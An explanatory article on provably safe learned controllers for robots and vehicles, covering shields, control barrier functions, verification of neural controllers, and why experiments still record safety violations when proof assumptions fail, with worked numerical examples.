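# Why provably safe learned controllers still record violations in experiments

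## What does it mean for a learned controller to be provably safe?

A learned controller is a program, today usually a neural network, that steers a machine using a rule found in training rather than one written by an engineer, as in older controllers. Researchers call it provably safe when there is a theorem that the machine never enters a forbidden state. The theorem may apply to the controller itself or to a filter placed around it. Research on provable safety draws on control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, and on formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

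Experiments with provably safe learned controllers still record forbidden states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot trial in which a safety value briefly fell below zero, which it should never do. A physical margin around the obstacles prevented a collision while the filter brought the value back up.

The trial did not refute the theorem behind the filter, because every theorem of this kind is conditional. The specification holds if the model covers the real system, the system starts in a safe state, and the code computes what the proof describes. The model is the mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. The specification is the formal statement of what must never happen, and a violation is a recorded state or event that the specification forbids. The robot filter's theorem assumed a static environment,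 an accurate model, full knowledge of the robot's state, a learned safety function that meets a certain inequality, and an optimizer that never has to relax its constraint. The experiments supported the last two assumptions but did not prove them.

A safety proof shows that a controller is safe if certain assumptions hold. If an experiment still records a violation, either an assumption was false or the proof contains a mistake, so the useful question is which assumption failed.

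"Safety" here means only that bad things do not happen, so a car that stays parked at the side of the road forever is safe. Provable safety is a stronger guarantee than most research on safe learning offers. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of method: those that merely discourage unsafe behaviour, for instance with a penalty during training, those that bound its probability, and those that exclude it. It reserves "provably safe" for the last kind, which exclude unsafe behaviour both during and after training.

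### Safe now and safe from now on

A state can satisfy the specification even when a later violation is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible. Most proofs therefore use a subset of the currently acceptable states, called a control invariant set. From each state in this set, there is always an allowed input that keeps the system inside it.

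One can write the set down for a car driving straight at a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in m/s, and suppose the brakes can slow the car at no more than 5 m/s². The car then needs v²/10 metres to stop, and the control invariant set consists of all states with d − v²/10 ≥ 0. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres, so it is inside the set when it is 12 metres from the wall. At 9 metres it is outside the set, because no controller can prevent a crash even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of set for a model vehicle on a race track in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, and that set also shrinks away from the track's edge as speed rises.

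### Shields

A policy is the rule that maps the current state to an action. A shield checks each action a learned policy proposes and blocks or replaces any it cannot verify as safe. Krasowski and colleagues describe this check as a safety function φ(s,a), which equals 1 if action a in state s is verified as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may return 0 for a harmless action, but it must never return 1 for a dangerous one.

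To evaluate φ, the shield typically computes a set containing all states that the action could lead to, including under disturbances. It then checks that every state in this set meets the specification and has at least one further action with φ = 1. The second condition allows safety to be proved by induction. If the system starts in a state that has a verified action and executes one, then by the definition of φ the next state is safe and also has a verified action. The same argument applies at each later step, so the system stays safe until the run ends.

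A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows what such a check forbids. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and any valve setting must stay in place for three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can be closed, so a shield must refuse to open it from 94 litres upward, even though a tank at 94 litres breaks no rule.

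When the number of states is finite, a program can find the dangerous ones by working backwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this as a game between the controller and its environment. The program marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state whatever the controller does. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the discrete counterpart of a control invariant set. For continuous systems, Krasowski and colleagues mention that a shield can either use a control invariant set computed in advance and check only that the predicted next states lie inside it, or predict several steps ahead and require the prediction to end in a set already known to be safe.

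Some shields give a weaker guarantee. A probabilistic shield permits an action if, afterwards, the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. The overview notes that because the shield evaluates each step separately, a policy can take a small permitted risk at every step and exceed the threshold over the whole run. A collision under such a shield therefore does not necessarily contradict its guarantee.

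There are three ways to use φ. In action replacement, the shield replaces an unverified action with a verified one, either drawn at random or supplied by a simple failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. In action projection, the shield replaces an unverified action with the closest verified one. In action masking, the policy can select only verified actions. For a finite list of actions, masking means setting the probability of every unverified action to zero and rescaling the rest.

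The choice of method affects both how well the policy learns and how exposed the system is to small errors. Projection tends to put the action exactly on the border of the verified set, where a tiny numerical error can push it outside. Krasowski and colleagues ran into this when optimization problems suddenly had no solution, and they advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists. In their simulated benchmark, where disturbances came from the bounded set that the proof assumed, all three methods finished without a violation.

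### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) turns the question "inside the set or not?" into a number. It is a function h of the state x, non-negative on the safe set and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for a smooth h whose slope does not vanish on the boundary, a system stays in the set exactly when h is not falling at any point of the boundary. That condition has no force until the system is already at the edge. The version now in use, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present, extends it to the whole set:

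dh/dt ≥ −γ(h),

where γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h may fall fast, near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If γ(h) is simply c·h for a positive constant c, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−ct), which never reaches zero from a positive start.

A safety filter is any component that alters a proposed input as little as possible to keep the system safe, and a CBF gives a direct way to build one. Suppose the system obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the input, and the policy proposes the input π(x). At each control cycle the filter solves

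minimize ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ(h(x)).

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. Because it is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve many times a second.

For the car and the wall, we can use h = d − v²/10 and γ(h) = h, with time in seconds. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5), and the constraint becomes u ≤ −5 + 5h/v. When the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, h is 2 and the limit is −4 m/s². If the policy proposes gentle braking at −1 m/s², the filter changes it to −4 m/s², but it leaves a proposal of −4.5 m/s² unchanged. At the same speed 30 metres from the wall, h is 20 and the limit is +5 m/s², so the filter allows almost any acceleration.

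The theorem of Ames and colleagues has three conditions. Every state must have an allowed input that satisfies the inequality, since otherwise h is not a CBF. The slope of h must not be zero on the boundary. The filtered controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output cannot jump when the state changes only slightly. The first condition is the hardest to meet. Wang and colleagues note that no universal recipe for finding h exists, and many groups now train a neural network to serve as h. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, warn that such a network may not be a valid barrier function. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent one, or training on a finite sample may leave the inequality violated somewhere between the samples, so the trained h must be proved valid before the theorem applies.

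Ames and colleagues also expected real systems to leave the safe set occasionally because of noise and modelling errors. Outside the set, h is negative, so −γ(h) is positive and the constraint forces h to rise. In the robot trial, h dipped and recovered in this way. This recovery is valuable but weaker than never leaving the set, and whether a brief exit matters depends on what lies beyond the boundary.

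### Verifying the trained network itself

The remaining family uses no filter. Instead, a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a system meets its specification, analyzes the trained network and the model together. If the model predicts the next state as f(x,u) and the network outputs u = π(x), the two combine into a single function g(x) = f(x, π(x)), called the closed loop. The verifier starts from a set of initial states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. It repeats this computation, checking each time whether the set includes any unsafe states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes this as the common approach for neural controllers.

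The computed sets are deliberately too large. Suppose the state x is a number between −1 and 1, the next state is x + 0.1·π(x), and the verifier has shown that the network's output π(x) lies between −2 and 1 over that whole range. The next state must then lie between −1.2 and 1.1. The true range may be narrower, because the network may not output −2 when x is −1. The verifier is still sound, meaning that whatever it proves safe is safe. However, the excess can grow from step to step until the set touches the unsafe region, even if no real trajectory does. The verifier then fails to prove safety, but this does not show that the controller would crash.

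Modern tools keep the excess small. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains one such tool, α,β-CROWN, for control engineers. The verifier bounds a network's output by linear functions of the input, which preserves information about how the output depends on the input. Where the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the region and computes new bounds for the pieces, tens of thousands at once. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers machines that move continuously while their computers decide at intervals. Its method alternates between bounding the network's output at the moment of decision and following the motion while that output is held.

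Manganaris and colleagues think methods of this type need highly accurate, deterministic models and have worked mostly on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Networks that had passed a check of this type later crashed a real, small-scale racing car.

### Why the policy drops out of a filter's proof

Neither the induction for shields nor the inequality for barrier functions depends on how the policy was produced. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold largely independently of the learning algorithm, since the shield needs only the policy's inputs and outputs. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes safety filters as aiming at safety for any task policy. The policy may be a large network, a half-trained one or a few lines of hand-written code that drive straight at the goal.

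Many experiments test a safety filter with a simple hand-written policy. If the filter is claimed to be safe for every policy, one violation under a crude policy counts against the claim for learned policies as well. A test without violations is weaker evidence about learned policies, because a learned policy may push the system into states that the hand-written one never reached, where the model may be less accurate or the filter may have no safe action available. The safety claim for barrier-function filters also has a continuity condition. According to Wang and colleagues, the filtered controller is continuous only under additional conditions, and a policy whose output jumps can make it discontinuous.

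None of this holds for closed-loop verification. There the proof concerns one particular set of network weights, and any retraining voids it.

### Where the theorem can fail to apply

Designers often know which premises may not hold. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot, proves a theorem about a simplified model in continuous time, and lists what the theorem leaves out. The filter updates only ten times a second and checks its backup manoeuvre only at selected moments. The theorem also does not cover errors in how the legs follow commands, obstacles hidden from the laser scanner, moving obstacles missing from the model, or arbitrary noise in the scan.

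Across the field, the places where a correct theorem can lose its grip on the machine come to seven.

1. Time steps. Many proofs assume that the controller reacts continuously, while a real one decides at intervals and holds its input in between. The length of that interval is the sampling time. Thirty metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the car's filter permits an acceleration of 5 m/s². Held for a full second, that input leaves the car 17.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, a speed from which it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Dividing space into cells raises a similar problem, since a check at one point of a cell need not hold for the rest.

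2. Dynamics. If worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the model has 5, the car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop. Twelve metres from the wall the filter still computes a comfortable h = 2. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predicted set of behaviours contains everything the real system does.

3. Error bounds. A proof can allow for worn brakes or gusts of wind, but only up to a stated size. Engineers frequently estimate that size from data, and the largest disturbance in a data set may not be the largest there is.

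4. Sensors. The filter acts on the measured state. A shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision", but, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* observes, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

5. Feasibility and timing. A filter's optimization problem is feasible when at least one allowed input meets all the safety constraints. With several obstacles, or with weak motors, there may be none. Or the answer may come too late: Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that robot and surroundings keep changing while the computer senses and calculates.

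6. Arithmetic. Proofs use real numbers, and processors round. An action on the exact border of the safe set can land on the wrong side of it.

7. Code. The theorem is about an algorithm, and the machine runs somebody's implementation of it, with whatever bugs that contains. The verifier is a program too.

Some recorded collisions involve none of the seven, because the specification did not rule them out. Krasowski and colleagues mention that designers often weaken "no collision" to a legal or passive notion of safety, under which an unavoidable crash caused by another road user does not count as unsafe.

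## Which recorded violations contradict a guarantee?

Readers should check what the designers claimed before looking for the assumption that failed. Researchers use the word "safe" for four different claims, and a violation contradicts only the hard guarantee that violations never occur.

| Claim | What stands behind it | What one violation means |
|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | Training in which unsafe behaviour costs reward | Nothing that the designers had excluded |
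| Probabilistic guarantee | A theorem that bounds the chance of a violation | Little by itself, since only the rate counts |
| Unverified barrier function | A network trained on sampled states | Probably that the barrier condition fails somewhere |
| Hard guarantee | A theorem that excludes violations under stated assumptions | A false assumption or a mistake in the proof |

### Penalties and probabilities

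Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract reward for it. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the policy can still try any action. It usually becomes safer with training, but there is no guarantee that it will, and the designer may also get the penalty wrong.

Some methods of this type let the designer set a limit on the accumulated cost of violations, but they only steer the average towards that limit, so violations can occur even when it is zero. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box without touching hazards. With the limit set to zero, both methods still recorded violations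 in all eight task settings. With four pillars to avoid, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to about a tenth of that of plain PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores hazards. With a single small hazard, its cost was 1.6 times that of plain PPO.

A probabilistic guarantee does come with a theorem, and one has to do some arithmetic before calling a violation a failure. Suppose the theorem limits the risk to 1 in 10,000 at each step. If the steps are independent and the risk is exactly at the limit, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a violation is

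(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The chance of at least one violation is therefore about 63%. A controller that decides ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

One violation in such a run is what we would expect from the theorem. It is even slight evidence for the theorem, because a much higher risk would probably have produced more violations. Under the same assumptions, the chance of five or more violations is about 0.4%, so five would be good evidence that the true risk exceeds the bound.

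If the risk of a violation is at most 1 in 10,000 at every step, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps is at most about 63%. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 only on average over many runs, the general limit for the whole run is the sum of the per-step risks. That sum is 1 here, so even a violation in every run would be consistent with the guarantee. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, a designer needs a per-step limit of about one in a million.

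Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where nobody can put a firm bound on measurement errors or disturbances. Many shields computed by sampling have probabilistic guarantees, as do shields based on Gaussian processes (statistical models that attach an error bar to each prediction).

### Barrier functions that nobody verified

A filter whose barrier function h is a trained network has no hard guarantee until someone proves h valid.

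Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, measured how far training alone gets. Their main test was CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole. The policy received a reward of 1 for each step without a violation, and the episode ended at the first violation. The value of a state is the sum of the future rewards the best policy can collect from it, with each reward counting a little less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the cart can stay safe forever has the value

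1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If a violation is unavoidable within ten steps, the sum stops early and comes to at most 9.6. No state has a value between 9.6 and that of the safe states, provided that every state where a violation is unavoidable leads to one within ten steps. Subtracting a threshold such as 50 therefore gives a function that is positive on the safe states and negative on the rest. Tan and colleagues proved that this function is a CBF, and that a learned approximation can replace the exact value as long as its error stays below a limit at every state. In this example the limit is about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100.

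Even a seemingly generous allowance of 45 must hold at every state, including those that training never visited. The researchers could not check every state, so they sampled states and counted how many met the barrier conditions. A plain network met them at 48% of the sampled states, and a network whose output was restricted to between 0 and 100 met them at 75%.

The usual measures of learning did not predict how well the networks would work as filters. Networks that averaged 493 and 500 out of a possible 500 when they controlled the cart themselves averaged about 9 and 21 when they filtered a policy that acted at random. The best design combined the limited output range with extra training on unsafe states, but at least one of its 100 test episodes still had a violation. Tan and colleagues say this is because sampling gives only statistical evidence that a barrier is valid. None of these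 failures contradicts the theorem about barrier functions, because nobody had shown that the networks were barrier functions.

In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) measured how much of a barrier they could certify. They trained one network to keep a simulated car on a path and a second to serve as h, then computed guaranteed bounds on the rate of change of h along the boundary, where h = 0. They counted a piece of the boundary as certified if h was guaranteed to rise there, so that the car could not cross it outwards. They certified 99% of the boundary for a simple car model without wheel slip, 86% for a model with slip and inertia, and 91% in TORCS, a racing simulator.

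Qin and colleagues call the remainder a "leaking" area and state that such an almost-barrier no longer implies safety in the standard sense. The 99% is a share of the boundary's surface, not the probability that the car stays safe. If the controller tends to steer towards the uncertified 1%, the car may leave the safe set on every lap. The method does map the weak spots, and they use this map to alert a human driver before the car can reach one.

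### Certifying the barrier during training

For several years, the standard way to close this gap was to alternate between training and verification. A program trained a network on samples, and a verifier either proved the barrier conditions or returned a state where they failed. If they failed, the program added that state to its samples and trained the network again. Two methods from 2026 integrate the proof more tightly into training.

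*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual samples with whole sets of states. In the sign convention used so far, its three conditions are that h is negative on every unsafe state, is not negative on any initial state, and rises wherever it equals zero. At each training step, the program passes the entire unsafe region through the network and computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain every resulting value of h. Suppose the interval runs from −3 to 0.4. The upper end should be negative, so the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is a little over 0.4, and the next update lowers the upper end.

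The program handles the other two conditions the same way, except that the set of states where h = 0 changes whenever the network changes. The program finds this set again at each step by splitting the state space and discarding every piece that cannot contain a state where h = 0. Since the intervals can only overestimate the true ranges, a total loss of zero proves that the three conditions hold everywhere, and training can stop.

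On 13 benchmark systems with up to nine state variables, the method found a valid certificate from all ten random starting points. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the older loop, succeeded in 70% and 80% of its runs on two of the larger systems. A failed run is harmless because the tool returns no certificate rather than a false one. The method's success in every run also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. On one benchmark, a single-layer network did not reach zero loss within 10,000 rounds of training.

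Nine variables is a small number, and verification usually takes far more computation with each one added. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this for systems that preserve order. In a road network of this kind, more cars now can never lead to fewer cars later. If the unsafe states are those with too many cars, the worst case in any block of states is its upper corner, so a program can check a finite number of corners to cover all the states in between. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, using only queries to a simulator. They assume the order property based on what is known about the system, and the corner checks don't prove safety where that property fails.

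Either kind of certificate turns an unverified barrier into a hard guarantee about a model. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a known equation of motion as the model, while Alavi and colleagues use whatever the simulator computes. If a physical machine with a certified barrier still records a violation, an invalid h is unlikely to be the cause, and investigators can examine the machine instead.

### When the assumptions hold by construction

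The most direct test of a hard guarantee is an experiment in which the experimenter makes its assumptions true. The clearest example is the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, in which every filtered run finished without a violation. They simulated an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, and trained policies for both with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. Random disturbances changed the quadrotor's horizontal and vertical acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s², exactly the range covered by the safety proof. The proof also assumed that a disturbance stays constant between control decisions.

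After training, they ran 30 test episodes of the quadrotor for each combination of algorithm and safety method.

| Learning algorithm | Violation rate, no filter | Violation rate, with filter | Intervention rate of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.08 to 0.86 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.82 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.28 |
| DQN | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
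| SAC | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 to 0.52 |

It is easy to confuse the intervention rate with the violation rate, since the published results list them side by side. The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the policy's action. A value of 0.86 means that the policy proposed an unverified action at 86% of the steps and that the filter replaced every one. (The ranges here cover action replacement and projection. For action masking, Krasowski and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, which compares the size of the allowed set of actions with its size when the quadrotor hovers at its target.)

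The two rates together show how hard each run tested the filter. Continuous PPO, with an intervention rate of 0.86, was a severe test. Some of the filtered DQN policies hardly ever proposed an unverified action, so their clean records are only weak evidence about the filter. Discrete PPO had no violations even without the filter. The unfiltered pendulum policies also had none in the final test episodes, although they violated the specification during training. Zero violations therefore do not distinguish a guaranteed controller from one that learned to behave well under the test conditions.

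Zhao and colleagues obtained a similar result with the implicit safe set algorithm, a filter that needs no equations of motion. It relies on a safety index φ, which should stay at or below zero, the opposite sign convention from h. Apart from a small margin, the version they tested was

φ = d_min − d − k·(rate of change of d),

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed and k is a constant. Take d_min = 0.15 and k = 0.5. A robot at rest at a distance of 0.4 has φ = −0.25. If it approaches the obstacle at a speed of 1, φ rises to +0.25, although the distance is still acceptable.

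When the proposed action would leave φ too high at the next step, the filter searches from that action in several random directions. It doubles its step size until it finds an acceptable action, then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the edge of the acceptable set. It executes the action it found that is closest to the proposed one. If the search finds nothing, the filter scans the whole range of actions on an increasingly fine grid. The proof that an acceptable action always exists assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any time, an assumption Zhao and colleagues consider easy to meet in practice.

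Across the eight Safety Gym settings and five random seeds, the filtered policies recorded no violations at the end of training. They collected between 73% and 108% of the reward of unfiltered PPO. PPO-SL, an older filter tested for comparison, predicts the cost of an action with a linear approximation learned from data. Its violation cost was between 69% and 108% of that of unfiltered PPO.

The difference arises mainly because the two filters predict an action's effect in different ways. The implicit safe set algorithm runs the action in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Safety Gym, reads the result and resets the simulator to the earlier state. The same simulator then executes the chosen action, so the prediction cannot be wrong. PPO-SL uses an approximation that becomes inaccurate when the motion is strongly nonlinear, and it has no guarantee that a safe action exists.

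A simulator that is identical to the model can therefore test the parts of a safety argument that do not concern the physical world. If no violations occur while the filter is intervening often, that is evidence that the proof has no gross mistake and that the code implements it correctly. A violation is unusually informative, because model mismatch and bad sensors are already ruled out. The simulator cannot test whether a real quadrotor behaves like the simulated one. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably carry over to real systems, since engineers often use a simple model with an added disturbance term and can check that this model covers recorded behaviour. That check can miss behaviour that the recordings do not include.

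### How to find the cause of a violation

When a system with a hard guarantee records a violation on real hardware, several of the seven causes may look alike in the log because h falls below zero in each case. Investigators can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time.

The first thing to try is a shorter time step. If a proof assumes continuous control, the error in a single step grows roughly with the square of the sampling time. Halving the sampling time doubles the number of steps but quarters the error in each, so the total error should fall by about half. In the earlier example of the car 30 metres from a wall, holding the permitted acceleration for a full second made a crash unavoidable. Holding it for a tenth of a second leaves the car 29 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 11 metres.

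Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with a simulated wheeled robot that moved in steps of 0.01 seconds. One version of the filter assumed a step of 0.00001 seconds, which is nearly continuous. The safety index should have fallen steadily, but it jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. When the filter assumed the true step of 0.01 seconds, the index fell steadily until it was below zero. Only the assumed step differed between the two versions, so it caused the jump. On hardware, the test isolates the cause less well, because a shorter step also leaves the computer less time to find an answer.

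To test whether sensor error could explain a violation, the investigator runs the same controller in a simulator that matches the model and adds the measurement errors logged during the real run. If the violation appears with these errors and disappears with perfect measurements, sensor error is enough to explain it. The test requires an independent record of the machine's actual position, such as motion-capture data, because a faulty sensor's error can't be determined from its own readings alone.

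A test for model mismatch compares the measured state after each logged command with the set of states reachable in the model under that command. If a measured state lies outside that set shortly before the violation, and the sensors are sound, the machine behaved in a way the proof did not allow for. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that runs such a check continuously. One monitor restricts the policy to verified actions, while another tests whether the latest transitions still fit the model.

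The remaining causes are computational. The optimizer's log shows whether it found a feasible input and how long that took. To check for rounding errors, the investigator can recompute the filter's decisions from the logged states in exact arithmetic. If an accepted action is slightly outside the safe set, the filter accepted it because of rounding. A large discrepancy suggests a bug. If the exact calculation also accepts the action and every other test finds no problem, the investigator needs to recheck the proof.

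These tests can identify more than one cause. A slightly worn brake and a slightly long time step may cause a violation only in combination, so fixing either one removes it. An investigator who stops after the first successful fix will then blame whichever they tested first.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a robot completes 12 trials without a violation. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^12. Setting this equal to 5% gives

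p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

A robot that fails in 22% of its trials would still get through 12 trials without a failure about once in twenty attempts. At 95% confidence, 12 trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. For larger numbers of trials, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

It takes 299 clean trials to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to bring it below 1 in 10,000. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so twelve runs past stationary boxes do not bound the failure rate among moving people.

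Each entry in the quadrotor results is based on 30 episodes. If all 30 run without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 9.5%. Krasowski and colleagues can still expect a rate of zero because their simulation satisfied the assumptions of the proof.

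## What is lost when time and space are divided into steps and cells?

The condition for a control barrier function, dh/dt ≥ −γ(h), must hold at every instant. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations ...* (2024) that a filter would have to solve its optimization problem infinitely fast to ensure this. A real computer solves it once per sampling period and keeps the input constant until the next solution. The state keeps moving during that time, so an input that met the condition at the start may stop meeting it before the period ends.

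### What happens during one hold

A robot moves along a line towards a wall at x = 0. Its distance from the wall is x metres and the input u is its velocity, so dx/dt = u. With h = x and a constant γ, the barrier condition becomes u ≥ −γx. If the policy always drives at the wall as fast as it can, the filter outputs −γx, the fastest approach it allows. With continuous updates, the distance shrinks as x₀·e^(−γt), where x₀ is the starting distance, so the robot never reaches the wall.

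Now let the filter decide only once every Δt seconds. The robot keeps the velocity −γx for the whole interval, although the permitted speed falls as it gets closer. Its distance at the end of the interval is

x − γx·Δt = x(1 − γΔt).

With γ = 10 per second and Δt = 0.167 s, the factor in brackets is −0.67. A robot 0.30 m from the wall may drive at 3 m/s. At that speed it reaches the wall after 0.1 s and would end the interval 0.20 m beyond it. Starting further away does not help, because the permitted speed γx grows in proportion to the distance x, and the robot always reaches the wall after 1/γ seconds at that speed. The hold must therefore be shorter than 1/γ. For Δt = 0.167 s, γ must stay below about 6 per second.

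If the boundary is a painted line rather than a wall, the robot keeps going. At 0.20 m beyond the line, the condition requires it to return at 2 m/s or more. During the next hold, it moves to 0.13 m on the safe side, and the policy then drives it out again. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering".

Lowering γ is the simplest remedy, but it slows the robot near the boundary. With γ = 5, the robot may approach at only 1.5 m/s from 0.30 m away, half its previous speed. It then ends the interval 0.05 m short of the wall.

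The example is unusually simple because dh/dt stays constant as long as the input does. In most machines, dh/dt changes even while the input is held constant, and a limit on γ alone does not compensate for that change.

### States where the filter permits everything

The wall example suggests that a fast enough computer solves the problem. Brunke and colleagues found a case in which 1,000 decisions a second were not enough. They simulated a machine with a position p and a velocity v, using dynamics that they had identified from quadrotor data:

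dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −0.09p + 0.10v + 18.09u.

Their barrier function was h = 1 − 1.31p² − 4v², so the safe set is an ellipse in the plane of position and velocity. Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = −2.62·p·v − 8·v·(dv/dt).

The input u affects dh/dt only through the acceleration dv/dt, which is multiplied by v in this formula. When the machine is momentarily at rest, dh/dt is therefore zero whatever the input. The barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ −γ(h), which holds everywhere in the safe set, so the filter passes on whatever the policy proposes. A filter that reacted continuously would do this only for an instant, but in practice it happens for the whole sampling time.

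Control engineers describe this with the relative degree of h, the number of times one must differentiate h before the input appears. The definition of a CBF that Brunke and colleagues use requires a relative degree of one at every state. The ellipse meets this requirement except where v = 0, where the continuity condition in the theorem of Ames and colleagues also fails. At the tip of the ellipse with the lowest p, the filter requires an input of at least +0.01 if the machine is moving outwards, however slowly, but allows an input of −0.1 if the machine is at rest.

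The policy proposed an input of −0.1 at every step of the simulation. The machine started at p = 0.5 and v = −0.1 and ran for 15 seconds with a sampling time of 1 ms. It left the ellipse both with and without the filter. As its velocity approached zero, the filter stopped restricting the input, and the policy could push the machine outwards for a full step. The filter then became active again and pushed back. The resulting inputs ranged from −3.20 to 2.04, up to 32 times the size of the policy's proposal. Inputs this large arise when h is slightly negative and the machine is almost at rest. The condition then requires h to rise, and because the input is multiplied by a velocity near zero, only a very large input can achieve that.

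Brunke and colleagues repeated the test with a real Crazyflie 2.1, a 33-gram quadrotor. The filter was supposed to keep the falling quadrotor off the floor. The safe set was an ellipse covering heights from about 0.25 m to 2 m, and the policy reduced the thrust by a constant 5% of the quadrotor's weight. The quadrotor again left the safe set with and without the filter. The filter's corrections to the hovering thrust swung between −14% and +37% of the weight.

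The paper gives the sampling time of these flights as 0.167 s. A later experiment by the same group ran at 60 Hz, or one decision every 0.0167 s, so the earlier figure may have a misplaced decimal point. Both intervals are much longer than the 1 ms used in the simulation.

Both tests used a constant input as the policy, not a learned one. The violations still count against any claim that the filter is safe for every policy, but the tests don't show how often a learned policy would bring the machine to rest near the edge.

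### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to add a backup controller that is known to be safe. The modified filter keeps the input close to both the policy's proposal and the backup controller's output, giving the backup more weight as the input's effect on dh/dt shrinks. When the effect is practically zero, the backup controller takes over completely. In the simulation this removed both the chattering and the violation. On the quadrotor, where the backup was hovering thrust, the swings shrank to between −0.16% and +2% of the weight during chattering, and the quadrotor stayed inside the ellipse. The designer must already have a suitable backup controller, which must also steer the machine away from the states where the filter is inactive, since otherwise the policy never regains control.

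Rotating the ellipse by 30 degrees also worked in both tests. The rotation moved the line of inactive states, so the simulated machine crossed it during its first few steps, where the policy's input did no harm. However, the designer must know that the policy is harmless at the inactive states, which removes part of the appeal of filters. The rotated function may also no longer be a valid CBF, so someone has to verify it again.

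The last remedy replaces the ellipse with a polygon. Each edge has its own barrier function with a constant slope, and the designer can choose edges for which the input always affects dh/dt. In simulation, a polygon with seven edges prevented violations. With five edges on the real quadrotor, there was no chattering, but the vehicle briefly left the polygon before the filter brought it back. It never left the original ellipse, which was considerably larger than the polygon. Brunke and colleagues name model mismatch and the long sampling time as possible causes of these small violations. The flights did not distinguish between the two causes, though repeating them with a shorter sampling time could have done so.

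### Why a single smooth barrier is not enough

Safe sets other than this ellipse also have inactive states. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) prove in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* that such states occur whenever one smooth barrier function describes a closed and bounded safe set and the input acts on the system in the same direction at every state. Many physical machines meet these conditions.

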